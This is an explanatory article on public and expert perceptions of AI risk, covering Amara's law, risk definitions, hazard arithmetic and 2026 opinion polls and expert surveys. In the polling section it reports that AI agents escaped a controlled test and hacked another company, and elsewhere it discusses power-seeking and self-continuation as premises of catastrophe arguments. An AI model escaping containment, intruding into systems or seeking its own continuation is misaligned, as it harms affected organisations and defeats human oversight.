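# Public Perception of AI Danger: Are Near-Term Risks Overestimated and Long-Term Risks Underestimated?

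## What does it mean to overestimate near-term risk and underestimate long-term risk?

The dangers that people associate with artificial intelligence (AI) range from biased decisions, privacy breaches and self-driving car crashes to human extinction. Some of these harms already occur, while others would require machines far more capable than today's. Research on risk perception examines how people judge the likelihood, severity and acceptability of a danger. A common view is that people expect too much harm from AI in the near term and too little in the long term. This view adapts Amara's law, an old saying about technology forecasts. It is unclear whether the view is correct for the dangers of AI, and it is hard to test because "near-term", "risk" and "overestimate" each have several meanings.

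### Amara's law

An early version of the saying appears in *Libraries of the Future* (1965), where J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer, wrote that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called it "a modern maxim", so he wasn't claiming to have invented it. *Amara's Law*, a short web entry on Futility Closet, pairs it with the better-known version by Roy Amara (1925–2007), president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. In Amara's version, people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

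Nobody seems sure when Amara first stated his law. Futility Closet gives 1978, without a source. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley reports the recollections of Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo was certain that Amara had voiced the idea long before then, and guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He also recalled that Amara did not name the law, was uncomfortable with the name, and thought of the idea as an observation or rule of thumb. According to the quotation collection WIST (2023), Bill Gates published another wording in 1996 that set the short run at two years and the long run at ten.

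These versions differ on how long the short run and the long run are, and Amara's own wording has no dates. Ridley suggests that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. Testing the law against past forecasts requires fixing the dates first. Otherwise it can't be proven wrong, because any innovation that disappoints can be counted as the short run and any that exceeds expectations as the long run.

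The economist Shane Greenstein explains both errors in *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column for Digitopoly. In the short run, technologists overlook the friction a new tool meets in procurement, compatibility checks, training and people's existing routines. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, won dentists over only after it learned that they wanted coloured overlays to show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. In the long run, technologists overlook how changes build on one another. Streaming reorganised the whole music industry, but it depended on licences, payment systems and devices that came together over the two decades after Napster, the early file-sharing service. Just after Napster, one could reasonably have concluded that digital music would change little apart from creating work for lawyers.

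### From effects to dangers

Greenstein's account is about how technologists misjudge effects in general, both welcome and unwelcome. It doesn't automatically follow that dangers in particular are misjudged in the same way, or that the public makes the same mistake as technologists, and the claim about AI risk requires both.

Friction delays the harms that depend on wide adoption. Mass unemployment would require thousands of firms to reorganise their work, which they may do slowly. A single fraudster can act without reorganising a firm, so friction gives much less protection against misuse. The effect of accumulation on risk is also uncertain, because defences accumulate as well as dangers. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about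 the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He thought the world might cooperate as the danger drew near, as it did on ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. A technology's effect could therefore grow for fifty years while the danger from it shrank.

A person can accept Amara's law and still think that the public exaggerates the long-term danger of AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the law to AI in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, but that they probably underestimated its long-term prospects, by which he meant what the technology would be able to do. He also listed the arrival of an AI that "might try to destroy us" among the things that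 are not going to happen.

### Concern, estimate and priority

A view about AI risk can mean a level of concern, a risk estimate or a priority. Concern is how worried a person says they are. A risk estimate is the probability they give that a defined harm will happen by a specific date. A priority is a judgement about how much effort the harm deserves now, compared with other problems.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, use professional risk managers' definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with its consequence. They tentatively chart runaway AI that ends in human extinction as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias in automated decisions as extremely likely but lower in impact. A person can be very worried about the first because of its impact, or about the second because of its likelihood. A poll in which most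 respondents say they are worried about AI is therefore not enough on its own to show that they overestimate any risk.

A risk estimate also doesn't determine how high a priority the risk should be. Risk managers' four standard responses to a hazard are to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher point out that a company could agree with a warning about extinction and still tolerate the risk for the time being. Muehlhauser did not expect machines to be able to do most human jobs within two decades, but he wanted research on their safety to begin at once because he thought the research and coordination would themselves take several decades.

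At least one well-known exchange about AI risk went wrong because it confused when superhuman AI will arrive with whether to work on its risks now. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed an early arrival, as Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) recount in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible.

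Estimates of risk affect priorities. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, often rank AI as this century's leading existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

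### "Near-term" as a date and as a kind of harm

In debates about AI, "near-term" and "long-term" often refer to kinds of harm, with "near-term" meaning bias, privacy and job loss, and "long-term" meaning superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the two terms cover four separate distinctions: whether the AI system is current or much more advanced, whether its impact comes soon or late, whether the harm is well understood or speculative, and whether it is extreme. Authors switch between these distinctions, sometimes within one definition. The researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise with much more advanced AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, uses "existential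 threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as if they were the same thing.

The claim about over- and underestimation makes sense only if the words refer to dates. Near-term risk is then the chance and size of harm from AI within about five years of the judgement, and long-term risk the chance and size of harm more than about ten years after it. A harm that already occurs is a present harm. (The years in between fall under neither heading, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that researchers have neglected them for just that reason.)

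When "near-term" and "long-term" are defined by dates, they don't match the usual division between present harms and future catastrophes. Algorithms that disadvantage some groups today could entrench inequality for generations, so a present harm can also be a large part of the long-term risk. And someone who expects people to lose control of AI within four years is predicting a near-term risk, even if it sounds like a doomsday scenario.

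### What an estimate can be compared with

We can only call an estimate too high if we have something to compare it with. We can compare near-term estimates with what happened, but a single outcome proves little. Someone who gives a harm a 10% chance may well have been right even if it does not happen. A fair test is to collect many such estimates and check whether about one in ten of the harms occurred.

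Nobody yet knows the outcomes of long-term predictions. One substitute is expert judgement, but its quality is disputed. Muehlhauser observed that AI scientists are experts at building systems but have a mixed record at predicting progress. He cited an analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which quantitative trend models tended to beat expert opinion. He added that such models are hard to apply to AI that matches humans across most professions, because that depends on breakthroughs in algorithms. A gap between public and expert views on some harm in 2060 is therefore evidence that they disagree, but weaker evidence of who is mistaken.

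Without a benchmark for the risk, we can't tell whether people overestimate or underestimate it, so it is too early to explain why. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps arguments on both sides, includes one argument that people are complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and another that a century of films and novels about robot takeovers has conditioned them to fear one. The first would explain why people underestimate the risk, and the second why they overestimate it.

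The other substitute for an outcome is internal consistency. An annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the annual hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance that it happens within those years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the risk is 9.6%. Over fifty years the risk is 39.5%.

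Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% within ten years and 12% within fifty. The second figure includes the first, so only two percentage points remain for the last forty years. If no catastrophe happens in the first decade, the risk over the next forty years is about 2.2%, or less than 0.06% a year, compared with roughly 1.05% a year during the first decade. Either this person expects the annual risk to fall almost twentyfold, or they are neglecting the later years. If the annual risk stayed at its first-decade level, the fifty-year risk would be 41%.

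| Assumed annual hazard | Risk within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every year | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 1.05% for ten years, then 0.06% | 5.1% | 10% | 12% |
| None for twenty years, then 1% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

There can be good reasons to expect the danger to fall steeply. Brooks argued that people will live with many lesser machines before any dangerous one and will adapt as they go, and someone who agrees might think the worst will be over early. The danger could also rise if systems grow more capable faster than safeguards improve. Arithmetic can't determine which is right, but it can show what a person's two answers imply about how the danger changes. One can then ask whether the person holds that view or whether the later risk merely seemed small to them, perhaps because they discount distant harms or misjudge growth.

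### Four positions

People may overestimate or underestimate each of the two risks, which gives four combinations. Serious writers have defended, or come close to defending, all four.

The popular claim is that people fear AI too much in the near term and too little in the long term. Muehlhauser's article for the World Economic Forum takes a similar view. He expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did and warned against confident claims that it was coming soon, but still considered it an eventual existential threat that deserved more work. In the same year, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, which quotes them, finds that policymakers tend to dismiss such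 concerns. None of these writers measured what the public believed. To support the claim, a study would have to show that people's risk estimates for near dates exceeded what then happened. It would also have to show that their estimates for far dates were lower than those of better-informed forecasters, or rose so little with time that no stated reason explains it.

Brooks thought both risks were overestimated. He ridiculed a news story's claim that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, noting that no robots then worked in American grounds maintenance, one of the threatened trades. Part of his case is now outdated. He wrote that a computer able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee had no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but current models answer such questions easily. His other argument, that equipment stays in service for decades and so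 slows change, does not depend on what the models can do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the usual reference for the long-term half of the position, that fears of eventual catastrophe are overrated. Evidence for the position would include near-term harms that fail to arrive when predicted and signs that the premises of the catastrophe argument are wrong. One such premise is that capable systems will seek resources and their own continued existence whatever goals people give them. If systems kept growing more capable without showing this tendency, the risk estimates that rely on it should come down.

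A third group thinks long-term risks get too much weight and present ones too little. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie call extinction through rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and worry that the topic may keep society from addressing the disruption AI causes today. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, share the worry about attention but say they also take long-term risks seriously, so their disagreement is more about priorities than probabilities. Arguments about priorities are common in this group. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher whom Sætra and Danaher cite, objected to talk of extinction because funding and attention are limited, an objection that could hold whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a million. Showing that people underestimate present risks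 in the strict sense would require a count of present harms and evidence that the public believes them to be rarer or milder than they are.

The remaining possibility is that people underestimate both. "Near-term risk is underestimated" then usually means that serious danger will arrive sooner than people think, not that people neglect bias or privacy. The obvious candidates for this view are the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, who asked for a temporary moratorium and warned of digital minds that nobody can reliably control. However, they might also have wanted to stop at once because of the long lead time that Muehlhauser had in mind. A record of abilities and accidents that came earlier than forecasters had predicted would support the view that danger will arrive sooner than people think. People could also underestimate both kinds of risk without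 superintelligence being involved. If current systems are already doing irreversible damage to equality and privacy, a possibility that Prunkl and Whittlestone raise, then anyone who underestimates the harm today also underestimates its later consequences.

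## How worried is the public about AI, and about which dangers?

Most Americans say AI worries them, and a large minority say they are very concerned that it could threaten human survival. Several pollsters asked about these worries between mid-September and mid-October 2026, soon after some alarming news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly quit because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. These polls mostly measured how worried people were rather than how likely they thought the dangers were, and the results vary a good deal with question wording.

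### Worry about human survival

At least three of these polls covered the end of humanity, each in different words. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the newest poll, by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October and put some questions to only half of them, according to The Pulse of NH's reprint of that story under the same title.

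| Poll | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Politico/Public First | The risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |

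The headline figures are 73%, 63% and 33%. Americans can hardly have changed their minds that much in a month, so most of the difference must come from the questions. Quinnipiac's was easy to agree with, because it is hard to say you are not even somewhat concerned about something that could threaten human survival. If we count only the strong answers, the polls nearly agree: 38% were very concerned, 37% thought destruction almost certain or a significant risk, and 33% called the risk of extinction high. Between a third and two-fifths of American adults seem to give a strong answer however the question is worded, and another quarter to a third will agree to something milder.

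People's overall judgments of AI depend just as much on how the question is worded. The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were not sure or did not answer. Three weeks later, 57% of ABC's respondents called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. Many people probably have no settled view of AI, but a majority of respondents call it bad when they have to pick a side.

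The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found 73% agreement, but with the much vaguer worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Someone who fears mass unemployment can agree with that as easily as someone who fears extinction.

### Which dangers worry people most

ABC's poll is the most useful for comparing dangers because it put several of them on the same scale. Of the five dangers ABC reports, Americans were most likely to see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), and greater economic inequality (54%). Extinction came last at 33% and was the only one that a majority did not consider a high risk.

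This order alone doesn't support the popular claim, because a person with accurate estimates could also rate dangers that are near or already present above a distant catastrophe. AI systems have already hacked into a company, and an unbiased person could think a repeat is likelier than human extinction. The order would be evidence of a mistake only if the gap between the two were wider or narrower than the facts justify, and "high risk" is too coarse a category to show that. It is also unclear what respondents took "risk" to mean. Risk managers count severity as well as likelihood, and by their definition extinction might rank first even at a low probability. The low figure for extinction suggests that most respondents were thinking mainly about likelihood.

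Loss of control ranks much higher when people judge what the government should do. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. This is the best evidence that the public thinks loss of control is both possible and important. But "human control" covers far more than preventing extinction, including, for example, a doctor's ability to overrule a diagnostic program. Respondents could also call every goal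 important, so they did not have to say which one they would give up.

Quinnipiac made people choose whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Just over half (52%) chose humans and 33% chose agents, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Americans ranked the two dangers in the same order in a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) adds that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though even more worry about misuse. Quinnipiac's 33% therefore does not measure how many people worry about autonomous AI.

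Five fears about AI rank among Americans' top 25 fears in a Chapman University survey, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI harming the political process ranks third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranks seventh. AI harming the environment ranks just below high medical bills, which are 18th. The other two are AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships. All five are about institutions and daily life, and none is about extinction. David Brancaccio of Marketplace describes the two highest as worry about AI's systemic effects, as opposed to "robots stole my job".

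Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek account of the same survey, reports that 51.9% of the 1,221 adults who answered online on 7–21 April 2026 were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, and 51.8% were afraid or very afraid that someone they love would fall seriously ill. With a sample of that size, chance alone can move a figure by nearly three percentage points, so several of the top ten fears could easily swap places. The survey also cannot show whether fears about AI have grown, because the researchers first asked specifically about AI in 2026, according to Gazzetta.gr. Marketplace nonetheless presents AI as climbing the ranks of American fears.

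### How concern has changed since 2023

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has tracked American opinion since 2021 by asking, in the same words each time, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below, from its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), are the percentages who were more concerned than excited. Each party's column includes independents who lean towards it.

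| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. It has stayed within two points of that level in the three years since, while AI systems have become far more capable. If the answers reflected people's current estimate of the danger, they would probably have changed over that time, unless people had already guessed in 2023 roughly what was coming.

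The question may also miss some change, because it measures the balance between worry and excitement. Someone who has become much more worried and much more excited since 2023 would give the same answer as before. Pew last surveyed Americans on this in June 2026, before OpenAI's disclosure and the September warnings.

Views on jobs have changed more. Pew found that the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The share who expected more jobs was 5% in both years.

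Concern about extinction has probably grown too, though not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Pew found that general concern about AI in daily life fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans over the same period. Conservatives and conservative Republicans are not identical groups, but the contrast suggests that people can grow more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming less worried that it might end humanity.

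Opinion has changed little over shorter periods. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in its March poll. The share in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who saw a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change no larger than the poll's margin of error.

### Party, age and experience with AI

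In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by 13 points, but by June 2026 Democrats were more worried by 7. Most of the change came from people at the ends of the political spectrum. Pew found that concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% to 63%, while the views of moderates in both parties hardly changed. Democrats and Republicans watched the same technology develop, so evidence about AI alone can't easily explain the reversal. Some partisans may be following their leaders. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which may make his opponents more likely to believe them, though Pew's figures don't test this.

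The partisan gap depends on the danger. It is wider on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans in ABC's poll called a high risk, than on extinction, where the figures were 40% and 24%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans think AI's risks are very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, but that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control.

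In a Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. But the same share of each group, 17%, thought destruction almost certain, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The two sides differed mainly on whether the risk was "significant", with 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters choosing that answer.

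Young Americans have become more worried about AI. In Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were more concerned than excited rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among older groups stayed level or fell. In ABC's poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Worry about work may be part of the reason, since the belief that AI will eliminate jobs has also grown most among the young.

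People who use AI tend to fear it less, at least in the Chapman survey. Among those who used AI tools at least once a week, 46% feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used them. Brancaccio could not tell from the data whether using AI increases trust or whether people who already like technology use it more. However, Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in around half of the countries where Pew asked, people who had heard or read a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses, partly because people who have heard little about AI more often say they don't know.

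### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew and its partners surveyed more than 42,000 adults in 36 countries outside the United States between February and May 2026, and combined the results with Pew's American surveys. In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. 444's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, puts the share who expect fewer jobs at 76% in Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States and 50% in Hungary.

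National income explains some of this. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares the median of 18 richer countries with the median of 18 middle-income ones.

| Median share of adults who… | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| are not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
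| expect a wider gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| are more concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
| are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |

People in middle-income countries are less worried about AI than people in richer countries, but they are hardly more excited. More of them have no opinion about what AI will do to jobs, and a median of 28% have heard nothing about AI, compared with 9% in richer countries. Their lower concern is partly due to a lack of information, so it could rise or fall as they learn more.

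Two large surveys from the same month seem to contradict each other on how people worldwide feel about AI. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Israel was the only country where more people were excited than concerned, according to 444. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports from a Gallup survey that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in the West. In 34 of those countries, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

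The most likely explanation is that many people feel both ways, so the balance depends on how a pollster sorts them. Ipsos' yearly survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people. Pew's question was also specifically about the increased use of AI in daily life, and someone may feel positive about AI while disliking how quickly it is spreading.

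American results are therefore a poor guide to world opinion on AI and jobs. Comparing American and world opinion on extinction is harder, because Pew's figures for other countries cover employment, inequality and daily life.

### What these answers cannot show

People can easily tell a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity without acting on that belief. Politico's poll gives some idea of how loosely such answers are tied to action. In it, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, but 48% wanted to pause development and 31% favoured continuing. So at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. They may have thought that a pause wouldn't work or that the benefits were worth the danger, or they may have meant very little by "moderate".

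Pollsters sometimes test whether people would accept drawbacks in exchange for safer AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But slower development isn't much of a sacrifice for the 53% who expect AI to do them more harm than good. A harder test would ask people to accept higher taxes or give up a tool they use at work.

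Polls about concern also don't measure how likely people think a danger is. Someone who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% is a share of people, and it would be the same if every one of them thought the chance was tiny. Verbal scales like Politico's come a little closer to a risk estimate, but nobody told respondents how likely an event has to be before the risk counts as "significant". Brancaccio suggests treating Chapman's ranking as a list of priorities, but it is even less suited to that than to estimating risk, because it measures how many people are afraid of each thing, not how much good an hour or a dollar spent on it would do.

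The lack of dates in the poll questions matters most for the claim about near-term and long-term risk. Quinnipiac asked about "future" systems, Politico about what advanced AI might "eventually" do, and ABC about the "growth" of AI, so a respondent may have been thinking of the next three years or the next three centuries. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist quoted in The Straits Times, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Whether or not it is right, that estimate can be compared with other people's. The public's answers to undated questions are equally consistent with all four positions on over- and underestimation.

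Pew's question about jobs has a 20-year time frame, which covers both the near term and the start of the long term. Respondents say whether they expect fewer jobs, but not how many fewer. Someone who expects mass layoffs by 2029 therefore gives the same answer as someone who expects a slight decline in the 2040s.

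## How do experts' judgements differ from the public's?

AI experts expect much more good from the technology than the public does. They also mostly rate its dangers as smaller, though they are equally or more worried about some harms. Researchers have asked both groups the same questions in at least three studies. They collected all the answers between early 2023 and late 2024, well before the events that alarmed Americans in the summer of 2026.

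### Answers to the same questions

The largest of these studies is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts between August and October. The experts had each written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 conferences, on subjects ranging from engineering to business, policy and ethics.

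| Share who… | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| think AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| are highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| are highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
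| are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

Experts and the public are 39 points apart on AI's overall impact, but they agree about bias and nearly agree about false information. So much of the gap must come from the benefits experts expect, because many experts are both optimistic and worried about AI. The public isn't always more pessimistic about jobs. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and 62% of experts expected fewer for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

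In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, about 71 developments that AI might bring within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and whether the development was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a range from −100 to +100. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) says they collected the answers in early 2023.

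On average, experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Brauner and colleagues describe these differences as small, and their statistics imply that being an expert accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people in perceived risk.

They also used regression to estimate how strongly perceived risk and benefit predicted each group's overall judgement. For the public, the coefficients were −0.36 for risk and 0.70 for benefit, so risk counted about half as much as benefit. For experts, they were −0.20 and 0.62, so risk counted about a third as much. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on a system's risks and benefits but disagree about whether to welcome it.

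The averages hide large differences between scenarios. The table gives a selection, rounded to whole points.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
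| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

If the experts were right, the public overestimated the chance of catastrophe within a decade but underestimated discrimination. The popular claim that people overestimate near-term risks would then be right about the most dramatic harms but wrong about a more ordinary one. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so a ten-point gap on any one of them could easily be due to chance, but the 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is too wide to explain that way.

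However, the public's −20 doesn't mean a 40% chance. Members of the public kept closer to the middle of the scale on almost everything, and even rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less useless than AI that helps people have better relationships. Some probably answered quickly or avoided the ends of the scale, which would make them look less sure of humanity's survival than they were.

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 machine-learning researchers and 396 registered US voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The survey covered 18 risks, including loss of privacy, terrorist attacks and extinction. Respondents gave the likelihood, as a percentage, that advanced AI would cause each one "in the next decade or two", and separately rated each risk's impact from negligible to catastrophic.

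Voters rated the risks as more likely and more severe than experts did, with regression coefficients of 0.31 for likelihood and 0.65 for impact. The two groups therefore disagreed more about how severe the harms would be than about how likely they were. Voters also rated existential risks in particular as more likely than experts did (0.66). Both groups thought existential risks were less likely but more severe than economic or ethical ones.

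This is compatible with the German finding that experts thought developments more likely, because the German list included many welcome or neutral ones, such as better health, while all 18 items on the American list were harms. Experts can expect AI to do more overall and still expect less harm from it. The American study can't show whether voters worried too much about the near term or the long term, because its time frame of "a decade or two" doesn't separate them.

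### What AI researchers say about extinction

AI researchers are often less worried than the public, but many do not think human extinction is a remote possibility. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

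Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the same question in the 2023 survey. The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. Respondents favour round numbers, and in 2024 only 51% gave 10% or more across three versions of the question, so slightly lower answers from a couple of dozen people would have pulled that pooled median below 10%.

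*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers three versions of a question about the risk of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One was about AI advances in general, another about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third about AI advances within the next 100 years. None was specifically about the near term, so the answers, like the opinion polls, can't show when respondents expect the danger to come.

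Researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2016. AI Impacts asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio reports that researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. But when the 2024 survey asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later, even though most readers would take the two questions to mean nearly the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

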